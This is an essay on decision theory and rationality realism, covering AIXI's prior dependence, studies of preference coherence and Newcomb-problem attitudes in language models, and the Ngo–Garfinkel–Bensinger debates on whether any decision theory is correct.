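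AIXI's hypotheses are computer programs, which it weights by length. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and the theory doesn't specify one. Formally, choosing a language means choosing a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. Each choice produces a different prior, the set of probabilities that the agent starts with.

The choice of programming language matters less if the only task is prediction. Solomonoff induction, which AIXI extends, predicts a sequence by combining the predictions of all programs, giving shorter programs more weight. If some program can generate the sequence without randomness, the number of mistakes is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program. A program written in one language can run in another with a translator of fixed length, so changing the language changes the limit on mistakes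 by at most a constant. The constant may be large, but it becomes negligible relative to the number of symbols predicted as the sequence grows.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no such protection. (Marcus Hutter had devised AIXI himself.) Their main construction, the dogmatic prior, can make AIXI follow almost any set of instructions. The proof goes roughly like this:

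1. Choose any policy that a computer could carry out, such as doing nothing. Rewards run from 0 to 1.
2. Describe a world that looks perfectly normal while the agent follows the policy, but gives it a reward of 0 forever if it once departs from it.
3. Mix this threatening world with an ordinary prior, giving the threatening world 1/ε times as much weight, where ε is a small number.
4. While the agent obeys, both parts of the mixture predict exactly the same observations. Nothing it sees can change their relative weights, so the threat keeps a probability of 1/(1 + ε).
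5. Disobeying is therefore worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. As long as the agent expects a reward above ε from obeying, it obeys.

With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that disobedience leads to permanent misery, so it never tests the belief. It can therefore do worse than if it acted at random. In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent earns a reward for each binary digit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI predict only a third of the digits correctly, whereas tossing a coin would get half right.

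Another construction, the indifference prior, makes every policy equally good for an agent with a fixed lifetime. It gives equal weight to every possible scrambling of the agent's actions during that lifetime, so the agent expects to see the same things whatever it does.

These results undermine the usual arguments that AIXI is the best possible agent. One argument used Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which adds up an agent's expected rewards across all computable environments, weighted by a prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. But AIXI with a badly chosen prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses a different prior, and on some measures an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score. Another argument was that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well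 in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has this property, because for any policy and any rival, one can invent an environment that rewards the policy and punishes the rival.

The strange priors are hard to rule out because, although Leike and Hutter agree that the languages behind them are unnatural, a general definition of "natural" is hard to find. Requiring a short translator to and from some standard language leaves open which language should be the standard. This requirement also helps less than one might expect, since with ε = 0.01 the dogmatic language needs at most 7 extra bits to run programs from the ordinary one. Markus Müller had earlier tried to derive a natural weighting of machines from how easily they simulate each other, but the weighting he wanted does not exist.

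More exploration would also help. An agent designed to explore enough eventually approaches the best possible performance, on average over time, whatever its prior, but to do so it has to take actions that it believes are very likely to be disastrous. The problem is less severe in environments where no mistake is permanent. In one class of these environments, a Bayesian agent that looks further and further ahead eventually acts optimally even if its prior was poor.

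Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. This damages realism in the 2020 sense, because unlimited computing power leads to a family of agents, some of them hopeless, rather than to one perfect reasoner. A realist could reply that one prior is objectively correct, though nobody has shown which. That reply is close to the claim in Ngo's original list that evidence determines the right degree of confidence.

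The idea of a single correct decision theory is less affected, because all AIXI agents apply the same rule to their beliefs and behave differently because they believe different things. Someone can consistently hold that there is one correct way to get from beliefs and preferences to choices, but many permissible sets of starting beliefs. They can't, however, appeal to "what a perfectly intelligent agent would do" as though it were a single answer.

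### Evidence from larger language models

Ngo and his friend disagreed about whether a scaled-up mind could still have a mix of contradictory preferences. Large language models offer some evidence because developers build them in a range of sizes. The evidence is indirect because a larger model is usually trained anew rather than enlarged from a smaller one.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders. To test whether the answers fitted together, they gave each outcome *x* a utility with an average μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and looked for the values that best explained the choices:

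P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the function that turns a gap measured in standard deviations into a probability. The formula predicted larger models' choices better, and these models had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a model tossed a coin for each pair, a quarter of all triples would form cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. Larger models' utilities for gambles were also closer to the average utility of the possible results, as expected utility theory requires.

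This partly supports Ngo's friend. In another experiment, however, Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various larger sums later. Larger models' answers fit hyperbolic discounting more closely, meaning that the value of a reward falls steeply over the first few months of delay and more slowly after that. Economists usually consider this inconsistent, because a hyperbolic discounter may plan to wait for the larger of two distant rewards but switch to the smaller one as it approaches. The same models can therefore become more coherent in one way and less coherent in another as they grow.

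The coherence of the pairwise choices is fairly robust. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), which is about how deployment context reshapes a model's preferences, acknowledges that this coherence survives rewording and translation into seven languages. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) devised a harder test in *Incoherent Values?*. They wrote seven versions of outcomes from the earlier list, ranging from least to most desirable, and had 100 of these ladders after discarding the unclear cases. They compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A model with coherent preferences should never become less likely to choose an outcome over the same alternative as that outcome moves up its ladder.

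On average, only 59.5% of the sequences passed. The best result was 80.1%, from Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. The models had little trouble recognising the order of the versions, and when they compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time. Coherence did not rise steadily with size in the GPT-5.4 family, but reasoning before answering improved it at every size:

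| Model | Sequences passed, reasoning off | Sequences passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, because a single dip in seven steps counts as a failure. If dips were independent, a model that went wrong at about 8% of the steps would still fail 40% of the sequences. Mazeika and colleagues treated small inconsistencies as noise around a stable utility, while Ajayi and colleagues counted each one as a failure. Both findings can be correct, since large models have a clear overall ordering of outcomes with many local contradictions in it. The contradictions were also concentrated in certain subjects, which looks a good deal like Ngo's patchwork. With reasoning on, 89% of the sequences about life and species passed, compared with 39% of those about personal freedom.

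It is also unclear how much these preferences guide what models do. In the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, free-form answers matched the option with the highest measured utility a little over 60% of the time. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translated Chinese texts. Attaching a consequence to the task that a model ranked highly did not reliably improve its work. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites a study by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence in models' actual choices.

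### How larger models fail

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured coherence in behaviour instead of preferences. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, as when a model keeps choosing the same wrong answer. Variance is the part that changes. They defined incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if all the error is bias and 1 if all of it is variance. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety.

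The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were less incoherent on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making the networks larger reduced bias faster than variance, so they apparently learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

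These results count against the idea that a more capable system automatically comes to pursue a single goal. They are weaker evidence about what happens in the limit of increasing intelligence, because incoherence is measured as the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose that a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, and a larger one has 1 of each. Incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.5, even though total error falls from 10 to 2 and variance halves. Incoherence in this sense could keep rising as a model's error approaches zero. Averaging several attempts also reduced variance, roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so some of the variance depends on how people use the models.

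Hägele and colleagues also argue that systems which optimise a fixed goal are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems. This is true but not very informative, because the same is true of systems that can play chess, and developers don't choose systems at random.

### Which decision theory models favour

The most direct evidence about decision theory comes from a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems that Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues introduced in 2024. Some questions test ability by asking what EDT or CDT recommends, and others test attitude by asking what the model itself would do. More capable models leaned more towards EDT. This was true even among models that were equally good at working out what the theories recommend, which suggests that stronger models aren't just better at applying a leaning that all models share.

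Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. In later figures from the group behind the test, the correlation between ability and rejection of CDT was 0.97 for Anthropic's models, 0.55 for OpenAI's, and 0.8 for all models combined.

The trend is better described as a move away from CDT than towards EDT. EDT gives the same answer as FDT and UDT on nearly all the questions, and when asked explicitly, models typically say they prefer FDT and UDT to ordinary EDT. Emery Cooper, who worked on the test, reviewed the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. Excluding a group of flawed questions, 17 remained. EDT and FDT give the same answer on 13 of these, so a preference for FDT over EDT does not explain most of the remaining disagreement.

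The flawed questions show how hard it is to measure an attitude. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* gives an example in which an AI assistant notices that a program will produce an agent that behaves more as CDT recommends than as EDT does, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 said no all four times. The test counted this as the CDT answer, although someone who rejects CDT could easily agree. Wording also matters for Newcomb's problem. In a separate test, Claude Fable took both boxes with the default wording, but only one when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers.

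*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) studied choices in a game instead of opinions about theories. Nine models played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma after learning how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. Their written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff, so they don't seem to have cooperated out of kindness.

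The other three behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100% similarity, treating the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it could not influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at higher similarity. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout.

Even the models that reasoned evidentially also had to assume something about what the other player does when it doesn't make the same choice. With the payoffs given earlier for the prisoner's dilemma, suppose that the other player copies the agent's move with probability *s*. If it defects the rest of the time, cooperating is worth 2*s* and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when *s* is above 50%. If it does the opposite of the agent's move the rest of the time, defecting is worth 3 − 2*s*, and cooperating is better only when *s* is above 75%. Kundu and colleagues found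 examples of both assumptions, though the first was much more common. Two agents can therefore agree about EDT and still act differently because they model each other differently.

### Convergence and shared training

If very different models kept converging on the same preferences and the same decision rule as they became more capable, Ngo's patchwork picture would look less likely. It would suggest that minds improve in a common direction, even if nobody could yet describe where it leads. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models resemble each other more, but they suspect this is because the models are trained on much of the same text. Some of what the models share also doesn't look like ideal rationality. For example, they calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

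The same doubt applies to the move away from CDT. Researchers have suggested that Anthropic's models learned it from LessWrong or from writing influenced by LessWrong, that other developers trained their models on Claude's answers, or that training several agents together favoured this kind of reasoning. Nobody has established which explanation is right. If the first two are correct, the models' answers are not independent evidence, and each additional model that gives the same answer adds little.

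Disagreement among today's models is weak evidence against convergence, because they may not yet be intelligent enough to converge. A better test would be to remove all discussion of Newcomb's problem and similar cases from the training text of several unrelated models, and check whether the more capable ones still rejected CDT. If they did, researchers would need new questions to tell whether the models were converging on EDT, FDT or UDT.

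## What it means to call a decision theory correct

Even if every capable mind came to follow the same decision rule, they might all be mistaken, so someone could still ask whether the rule was correct. Ngo and Garfinkel discussed what this question means in September 2019, in the comments on Garfinkel's essay *Realism and Rationality*.

### Success and obligation

A Bayesian's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, and she revises them by Bayes' rule when she gets new evidence. Garfinkel had written that rationalists often talk as if this were the correct way to think. Ngo replied that they might mean either of two things:

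- **The success claim:** for anyone who wants to understand the world, or has another goal that depends on understanding it, Bayesian reasoning works better than any other approach, given unlimited computing power.
- **The ought claim:** everyone should reason as a Bayesian, whatever their goals.

Ngo called the success claim empirical. In 2019, he understood realism about rationality as roughly this claim and a few similar ones, on which some simple ideas describe the agents who do well at their goals. He thought only the ought claim committed anyone to normative realism, the view that there are facts about what an agent should do or believe. He doubted that many rationalists accepted the ought claim, and he suggested testing this by asking whether someone whose only goal is to have false beliefs right now should believe true things anyway, if nothing of moral importance depends on it. Someone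 who accepts the ought claim has to say yes.

A person can accept claims about success without accepting any claims about what people ought to do. If one theory of physics is true, using it is the most accurate way to model the universe, but it doesn't follow that anyone should want an accurate model. The reverse is also possible. Garfinkel mentioned theories on which people shouldn't consider certain traits when forming impressions of others. Someone could accept such a theory while admitting that it makes her impressions less accurate. Garfinkel also said that normative realism would be true even if the only fact about what people should do were that the tallest man in the world should smile more, which has no bearing on how anyone should reason.

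### Advice that begins with "if"

Garfinkel agreed that the ought claim might not be common. He thought many rationalists held something in between, that if you want to understand the world, you should be a Bayesian. He regarded this as normative too. A "should" claim can be normative even when it is conditional. For example, "You should give money to charity if you have enough to live comfortably" is plainly a claim about what people ought to do.

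Ngo called this a crux of their disagreement. He distinguished moral demands that apply under certain conditions from advice about how to reach a goal, which he thought was only a statement of fact. For example, "If you want to get to the bakery, you should turn left" means that turning left is the most convenient way there. Similarly, someone can say "If you want to murder someone without getting caught, you should plan carefully" without endorsing anything.

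Garfinkel's best reply used a mathematical example. Suppose a speaker says that Bayesian updating has a certain convergence property, given infinite experience and computing power, and that people who want to understand the world should therefore be Bayesians. If the advice merely repeated the theorem, nobody who accepted the theorem could intelligibly reject the advice. But a listener who accepts the theorem could still object that people have finite lives. He might prefer a more cautious rule that lowers his risk of being badly wrong about something important.

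Ngo answered that the advice tacitly assumes that the theorem is a reason to expect rough, practical versions of Bayesian reasoning to work well. That is an ordinary factual claim, and the listener may simply be disputing it. He treated Garfinkel's next example the same way. Alice says meat is the most effective source of protein, so people who want protein should eat meat. Bob, who cares about animals, says they shouldn't, however much they want protein. According to Ngo, Alice is assuming that her listeners' other goals are the usual ones, and Bob wants to change what people count as usual. Jumping off a cliff without a parachute is likewise a quick way to feel excited, but recommending it to people who want excitement is bad advice, because they generally also want to live.

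Ngo's account works well when a goal determines what counts as success, but it is harder to apply when people who agree about the prize and the odds disagree about how much risk to take. Garfinkel described a lottery ticket that costs a dollar and has a one-in-a-billion chance of paying a billion and one "win points". If a dollar is worth one point, the ticket is worth slightly more than its price on average, so an agent who maximises expected winnings buys it and almost certainly loses. An agent who maximises the expected square root of its winnings values the ticket at about 0.00003 and the dollar at 1, so it keeps the dollar. Both agents satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, which require an agent to maximise the average of some function of the outcomes but don't specify the function.

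Defining the word "reasonable" doesn't settle which of the two agents is reasonable. If "you should buy the ticket" just meant "buying it maximises your expected winnings", a theorist who recommended buying would be stating a tautology, and one who advised caution would be denying it. Yet they seem to really disagree. Garfinkel took this point from the philosopher Derek Parfit and made it with a similar gamble involving a year of torture. Ngo could reply that the two agents have different goals, since one wants a high average and the other wants security. But then we can't use the success claim to choose between them, because each does best by its own standard.

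Ngo later added an intermediate position, on which words like "goal" and "belief" only make sense for Bayesians with utility functions, and every other account of agency is hopelessly flawed. This comes close to normative realism because it leaves only one possible theory of agents, but it isn't a claim about what anyone should do. It also wouldn't settle the dispute about Newcomb's problem, because agents that follow CDT, EDT and FDT all have probabilities and utilities.

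### Garfinkel's argument about decision theory

*Realism and Rationality* turns the distinction into a challenge to people who work on decision theory. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. To call a decision theory correct is to say that it gives a true account of what agents should do.
2. If normative realism is false, there are no truths about what agents should do.
3. So if normative realism is false, no decision theory is correct.
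4. Many rationalists reject normative realism.
5. Many rationalists also argue that CDT and EDT are incorrect and that a newer theory, such as FDT, is correct.

Anyone who fits both of the last two descriptions has to give something up. Garfinkel compared such a person to an atheist who enthusiastically follows theologians' debates about which god is the true one, though he added that he himself was mostly confused.

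The fifth premise is easy to support. Yudkowsky and Soares describe what "correct decision-making" centres on and defend FDT as a normative theory. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares treat CDT and EDT as the leading theories of rational action and argue that both face fatal counterexamples.

Garfinkel defended the first premise using Newcomb's problem. Practically everyone accepts that an agent we learn will take one box is likely to get a million dollars, that it would get more by taking both boxes if their contents were held fixed, and that it would not have got more if it had been born a two-boxer. If there is no further fact about what the agent should do, Garfinkel could not see what was left to argue about, except that some people like one-boxing and others like two-boxing, as some prefer tennis and others soccer.

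A supporter of FDT could fairly object that the list leaves out logical counterfactuals, which people do disagree about. But even if everyone agreed about them, a causal decision theorist could still deny that an agent should base its choice on them.

Garfinkel didn't exactly call himself a realist. He found it mysterious what property an act has when someone "should" do it, and he was more troubled by an argument from the philosopher Sharon Street. In her view, natural selection shaped people's intuitions about what they should do but couldn't select directly for true ones, so it would be a strange coincidence if the intuitions matched the facts. But Garfinkel also argued that denying realism is self-undermining, because if there are no facts about what people should believe, it can't be a fact that they should reject realism. Lukas Gloor, another commenter, replied that someone who gives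 up objective reasons can still care about whatever feels like a reason to them. The self-undermining argument is weaker than it sounds, because a view can be true even if nobody is obliged to believe it.

### How many rationalists deny these facts?

Wei Dai disputed the fourth premise. Dai more often met people who were realists about rationality but not about morality, and who could therefore argue about the correct decision theory without inconsistency. Their view is the fifth position in Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*. It holds that there are facts about what is rational but none about what everyone should value, and that a person who reflects on her values may reach different conclusions depending on whether she drank a cup of coffee first. The sixth position also denies that there are facts about what is rational. Dai says this might be true if, for example, no decision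 theory does better than every other in every situation and there is no obvious or widely accepted way to tell which one wins overall.

Garfinkel answered that the usual objections to moral facts also apply to facts about rationality. If it is mysterious how there could be a fact that people should promote happiness, it is equally mysterious how there could be a fact that they should satisfy their own preferences. This doesn't refute Dai's fifth position, but people who reject moral facts as too strange to exist need to explain why facts about rationality are less strange.

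Bensinger provided some numbers from a 2016 survey of the LessWrong community, in which 1,953 people chose one of five views about morality:

| View | What it holds about moral statements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Constructivism | Some are true, because an agent would accept them after rational deliberation | 39.5% |
| Subjectivism | Some are true, but their truth depends on people's opinions | 28.2% |
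| Substantive realism | Some are true, whatever anyone thinks | 17.7% |
| Non-cognitivism | They express attitudes and are neither true nor false | 9.5% |
| Error theory | They describe features of the world that don't exist | 5.1% |

Garfinkel conceded that his impression had probably been skewed, and that his objection might apply to a smaller part of the community than he had thought. By his definition, the first three views probably all count as realism, which would make about 85% of the respondents realists. Realism was less common in a poll that used a stricter definition. *Informal poll on moral realism among EAs at EAG Bay Area* reports that two friends asked about 50 people at an effective altruism conference whether there are moral facts independent of anyone's beliefs or desires, and about twice as many said no as yes.

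Both sets of figures are about morality, so neither directly measures how many people deny that there are facts about rationality. But many people chose constructivism, which explains moral truth by what an agent would accept after deliberating rationally. They seem to assume that some ways of deliberating are more rational than others, which fits Dai's description of the community better than Garfinkel's.

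### "Should" as shorthand

The commenter ESRogs accepted that no single property matches everything people mean by "should", but thought the word was still useful. Einstein showed that there is no absolute simultaneity, but a physicist can still say that two things happened at the same time, because people understand her to mean approximately the same time for someone on the Earth's surface. Similarly, "you should update by Bayes' rule" could be short for several ordinary claims, including that the rule produces the most accurate beliefs and that accurate beliefs are in the listener's interest. ESRogs thought that calling this view "anti-realism" was like calling Einstein an anti-realist about space.

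Treating "correct" as shorthand is a good defence of the way rationalists talk, but it is less helpful to someone who thinks there is one correct decision theory. A dispute about whether two events were simultaneous ends once the speakers specify a frame of reference. If "correct" is shorthand in the same way, the dispute about Newcomb's problem should end once each side says which of Garfinkel's questions it is asking. It would continue only if both sides agreed on a fuller meaning of "correct" and still disagreed about which theory fits it. The obvious candidate for that meaning is something like "gets the best results", so they would be arguing about how to compare results.

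### Criteria of rightness and decision procedures

Part of the confusion comes from two uses of the phrase "decision theory". Philosophers usually mean a criterion of rightness, a standard for which acts are rational, whether or not anyone reasons by it. AI researchers often mean a decision procedure, a method or algorithm that an agent uses to choose. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, explains the difference with chess. The standard for success is checkmating the opponent's king first, but a player who relied on that standard alone would do badly. She also needs rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early.

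Garfinkel argued that someone can believe CDT is the true criterion and still advise against building an agent that follows it. Suppose a causal decision theorist is programming a robot that will face Newcomb's problem tomorrow. The predictor will read the program tonight, and the robot can't rewrite itself. The programmer's choice will therefore affect what the predictor puts in box B, so by the standard of CDT, the programmer should build a one-boxer. Tomorrow, when box B is already full or empty, the robot's choice will be a $1,000 mistake by the same standard. The two verdicts are consistent because the programmer's act and the robot's act have different effects.

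In one of Garfinkel's cases, no agent can obey CDT throughout. Before a perfect predictor fills the boxes, an agent can have brain surgery that guarantees it will take one box. CDT recommends the surgery, so refusing it is wrong by CDT's standard. But an agent that has the surgery will later take one box, which is also wrong by that standard.

So a decision theory could be true as a criterion but a poor choice of program. Still, the criterion a programmer accepts can affect which program they choose. If the predictor had filled the boxes before the programmer chose, nothing the programmer did could change their contents, and CDT would recommend building a two-boxer. An evidential decision theorist might well disagree if the predictor had foreseen the programmer's choice. If the prediction came after the choice, both would build the same machine.

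The FDT paper can be read both ways. Yudkowsky and Soares call their theory a "normative principle for action", which sounds like a criterion, but they also describe a rational agent as one who follows a particular decision procedure. MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* concludes that they are mostly looking for the best procedure, and that FDT is therefore "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT. MacAskill preferred to apply CDT to everything, including acts, characters and rules. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma might then be the right act even if it is right to be a cooperative person, for instance because other people can tell what she is like and treat her accordingly.

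### Bensinger's defence of the criterion

Bensinger rejected this account of MIRI's work in a later exchange with Garfinkel. He said that MIRI's researchers cared mainly about the criterion of rightness. They had chosen the name "functional" over "algorithmic" because the theory is about which choices an agent should produce, rather than the steps by which it reaches them. An FDT agent can cooperate with another agent whose choices match what FDT recommends, whatever computations led to them. According to Bensinger, the researchers wrote out algorithms because doing so helps show what a criterion recommends, and philosophers who defend CDT had done the same where its advice was unclear.

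He also thought it counted against CDT that it can recommend its own replacement, which makes it what philosophers call self-effacing. Garfinkel agreed that this was some evidence against CDT but pointed out that the argument needs an extra premise. If agents who follow CDT do worse over their lives than agents who follow some other procedure, and agents should adopt whichever procedure serves them best, then they shouldn't adopt CDT as a procedure. To conclude that CDT is false as a criterion, one must also assume that the true criterion never recommends against following itself.

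Garfinkel knew of no support for that premise except intuition, and he had a stronger opposing intuition that it can't be rational to choose an option that will definitely make things worse. Many people think that utilitarianism is self-effacing too, because constant calculation takes time and effort and puts other people off, but they don't usually treat this as a refutation.

Bensinger asked what could make it true that a rational agent never makes things worse. By comparison, people can settle whether carbon atoms have six protons by examining carbon, and whether pawns can move backwards by consulting the rules of chess. He was willing to accept "nobody knows yet" as a temporary answer. Garfinkel allowed that there might be nothing that makes the intuition true, in which case no criterion would be correct. Bensinger was inclined to look for the answer in what people value and what helps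 them get it. If he is right, calling a decision theory correct is closer to Ngo's success claim than to the irreducible "should" that Garfinkel had in mind.

A more recent proposal stops disputing the criterion. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) treats the hard cases as raising a separate consideration, something like cooperating with one's past self, instead of building the intuitions about them into a theory of rational choice. A one-boxer could then keep one-boxing and still use "rational" to mean what CDT recommends. One reader objected that this concedes too much too early. Before accepting that people should sometimes force their future selves to be irrational, the reader wanted to rule out a more elegant account of rationality that would never require it.

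### Five claims under one name

People in these debates have used "realism", or talked about a "correct" theory, to mean at least five things. Different evidence bears on each:

| Claim | What it says | What could count for or against it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple laws (Ngo, 2018) | A simple, precise theory describes reasoning and intelligence | Whether anyone finds such a theory, and whether it explains real minds or AI systems |
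| Success (Ngo, 2019) | Certain ways of thinking do best for almost any goal | Proofs and experiments, once people agree how to measure success |
| A well-defined limit (Ngo, 2020) | Reasoners approach perfect rationality as they become more intelligent | Theorems about ideal agents, and whether independently trained systems converge |
| Normative realism (Garfinkel, 2019) | There are facts about what an agent should do or believe | Philosophical arguments such as Street's; no experiment tests it directly |
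| One correct criterion | A single decision theory gives the true standard of rational action | Its verdicts on particular cases, the principles it violates, and whether there are any normative facts for it to state |

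## Whether performance can single out one decision theory

Bensinger wanted to explain "correct" in terms of what people value and what helps them get it. The simplest such explanation is that the correct decision theory is the one whose followers get the most of what they want. This requires no irreducible "should", and it seems to turn a philosophical dispute into a comparison of how much each theory's followers get.

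### The success-first standard

Yudkowsky and Soares rest their case for FDT on this standard. They score a kind of agent by the average utility it would get if it faced a dilemma repeatedly. They expect an agent that takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion to score best across the two, a combination that neither CDT nor EDT recommends. They also argue that if followers of FDT get more out of life, it would be odd for another theory to be correct, because loving parents would then have to keep the correct theory from their daughter.

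The idea is older than FDT. In 1986 the philosopher David Gauthier held that a disposition to choose is rational if and only if the agent can expect to do at least as well with it as with any other. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that the money EDT wins in Newcomb's problem doesn't vindicate it, because the success doesn't generalise. For instance, if both boxes are transparent, an evidential agent that sees the million takes the $1,000 as well, so a good predictor leaves box B empty. Bensinger placed MIRI's work in this tradition. He thought success had been a hard standard to defend while the only candidates were CDT and EDT, because each beats the other in some problems. In his view, UDT made the standard more credible because there was a strong case that it beat both, as far as any theory can.

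One of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases shows how the scoring works. A blackmailer has a secret that would cost the agent $1,000,000 if it came out, and would also hurt the blackmailer. She can start a program that will publish it unless the agent pays her $1,000, but she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Once the blackmail letter arrives, CDT and EDT both recommend paying. The blackmailer knows this, so CDT and EDT agents get letters and lose $1,000. An FDT agent refuses, so a perfect predictor doesn't blackmail it. If the probability that she mistakes a refuser for a payer is *e*, refusing costs *e* × $1,000,000 on average, which is less than $1,000 if *e* is below 0.1%.

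Defenders of two-boxing have long replied that Newcomb's predictor just rewards irrationality. A suitably chosen predictor could make any theory look good. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet and does well when a predictor pays only its followers. They grant that no theory wins everywhere, and limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that dilemma. They argue that Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense because the predictor doesn't care why an agent takes one box. When they wrote, they had not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which functional decision theory (FDT) loses to a rival.

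### Eight ways to compare two theories

*Decision Theory Anti-realism*, a post from a blog devoted to rejecting realism about rationality, argues against the idea that scores like these can single out one decision theory. It says that people can argue about the best decision theory as programmers argue about the best language, but not as chemists might argue about the structure of benzene. Turing machines and register machines are both legitimate formal models of computation, and people use whichever suits the question; nobody asks which is the true one.

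The author accepts that "leads to better outcomes for the agent" looks like a clear standard, and thinks it is clear enough for everyday life. But a physical agent's make-up and the laws of physics determine what it does, so any claim about how it would have done with a different choice is about something that couldn't have happened. The author illustrates the problem by inventing Floating Decision Theory, which matches CDT except that it recommends that people who have fallen off the Empire State Building float gently to the ground when they pass the fifth floor. Floating would be better than falling, but the theory deserves no credit for recommending it, because people can't float. Newcomb's problem has a subtler form of the same fault, since it treats both choices as open while assuming the agent is so predictable that only one is possible.

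A reader objected that a decision theory only has to handle the options people really have, and that anyone who suddenly remembered wearing flying boots should float. This answers the joke but doesn't settle which options a predictable agent has.

The author then lists eight things that "theory X is better than theory Y" might mean:

1. If a miracle overrode the agent's programming at the moment of choice, it would do better choosing as X recommends than as Y does.
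2. Actual agents who more often make X's choices do better than those who more often make Y's.
3. Actual agents who adopt and apply X do better than those who apply Y.
4. If a miracle changed how the agent was originally made, it would do better with a make-up that tends to produce X's choices.
5. The same, but with a make-up that applies X itself.
6. Agents whose programming inclines them to adopt X, once they consider the matter, do better.
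7. Programmers who write agents that reason their way to X's choices produce agents that do better.
8. Programmers who are themselves inclined to accept X produce agents that do better.

Which choice performs better in Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion depends on the reading. Two-boxing wins on the first reading, because a miracle that happens after the predictor has left can't empty or fill a box. One-boxing wins on the second, because most actual one-boxers are rich, but that reading also favours giving up smoking in the smoking lesion. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000, and the chance of cancer is 99% with the lesion and 1% without it. In the extreme case where everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, abstainers average $990,000 and smokers $11,000, the same as one-boxers and two-boxers respectively in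 Newcomb's problem.

So anyone who only counts the winnings of people who make each choice has to prefer EDT to FDT. FDT comes out ahead in both Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion on something like the fourth and fifth readings, where the imagined change happens when the agent is made. Making an agent a one-boxer before the prediction leads to it getting rich, and making it a smoker gains it $1,000 without causing the lesion.

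The author concludes that once people say exactly which comparison they mean, they have nothing left to debate. For example, if the comparison treats a choice as a small miracle that suspends the laws of cause and effect, CDT gives the best results by definition. The author calls this a strong preliminary case rather than a proof. Someone might yet discover that competent English speakers all have one precise standard in mind, but that discovery would be about how people use English.

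One reader thought that the notion of an "outcome" was even more open to criticism. Suppose a man buys a luxury sedan, trades it for a motorcycle and the motorcycle for a sports car, paying a little extra each time, and then sells the sports car. He ends up $15 poorer, but his choices need not be irrational, because he enjoyed driving all three. If agents can also care about how they decide, even a complete record of their winnings won't show who did best.

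### The same game scored in different ways

A prisoner's dilemma illustrates the point without any predictors. If both players cooperate, each scores 3. If both defect, each scores 1. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player scores 0. Suppose two machines play this game using the same algorithm, which cooperates. Would a defecting algorithm do better?

If someone replaces the cooperating algorithm in one machine with a defecting one, and the other machine can't detect the change and keeps cooperating, the defecting algorithm scores 5 where the cooperating one scored 3. If someone replaces the algorithm in both machines, the defecting algorithm scores 1 where the cooperating one would have scored 3. The game and the algorithms are the same, but the ranking reverses because only the first comparison holds the other player fixed.

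In intermediate cases, a change to one machine spreads to the other with probability *q*, and the defecting algorithm scores 5(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 5 − 4*q*, on average. That is more than 3 when *q* is below one half. A hacker with access to one machine should therefore install the defector and a company that supplies both should ship the cooperator, even though both understand the game correctly.

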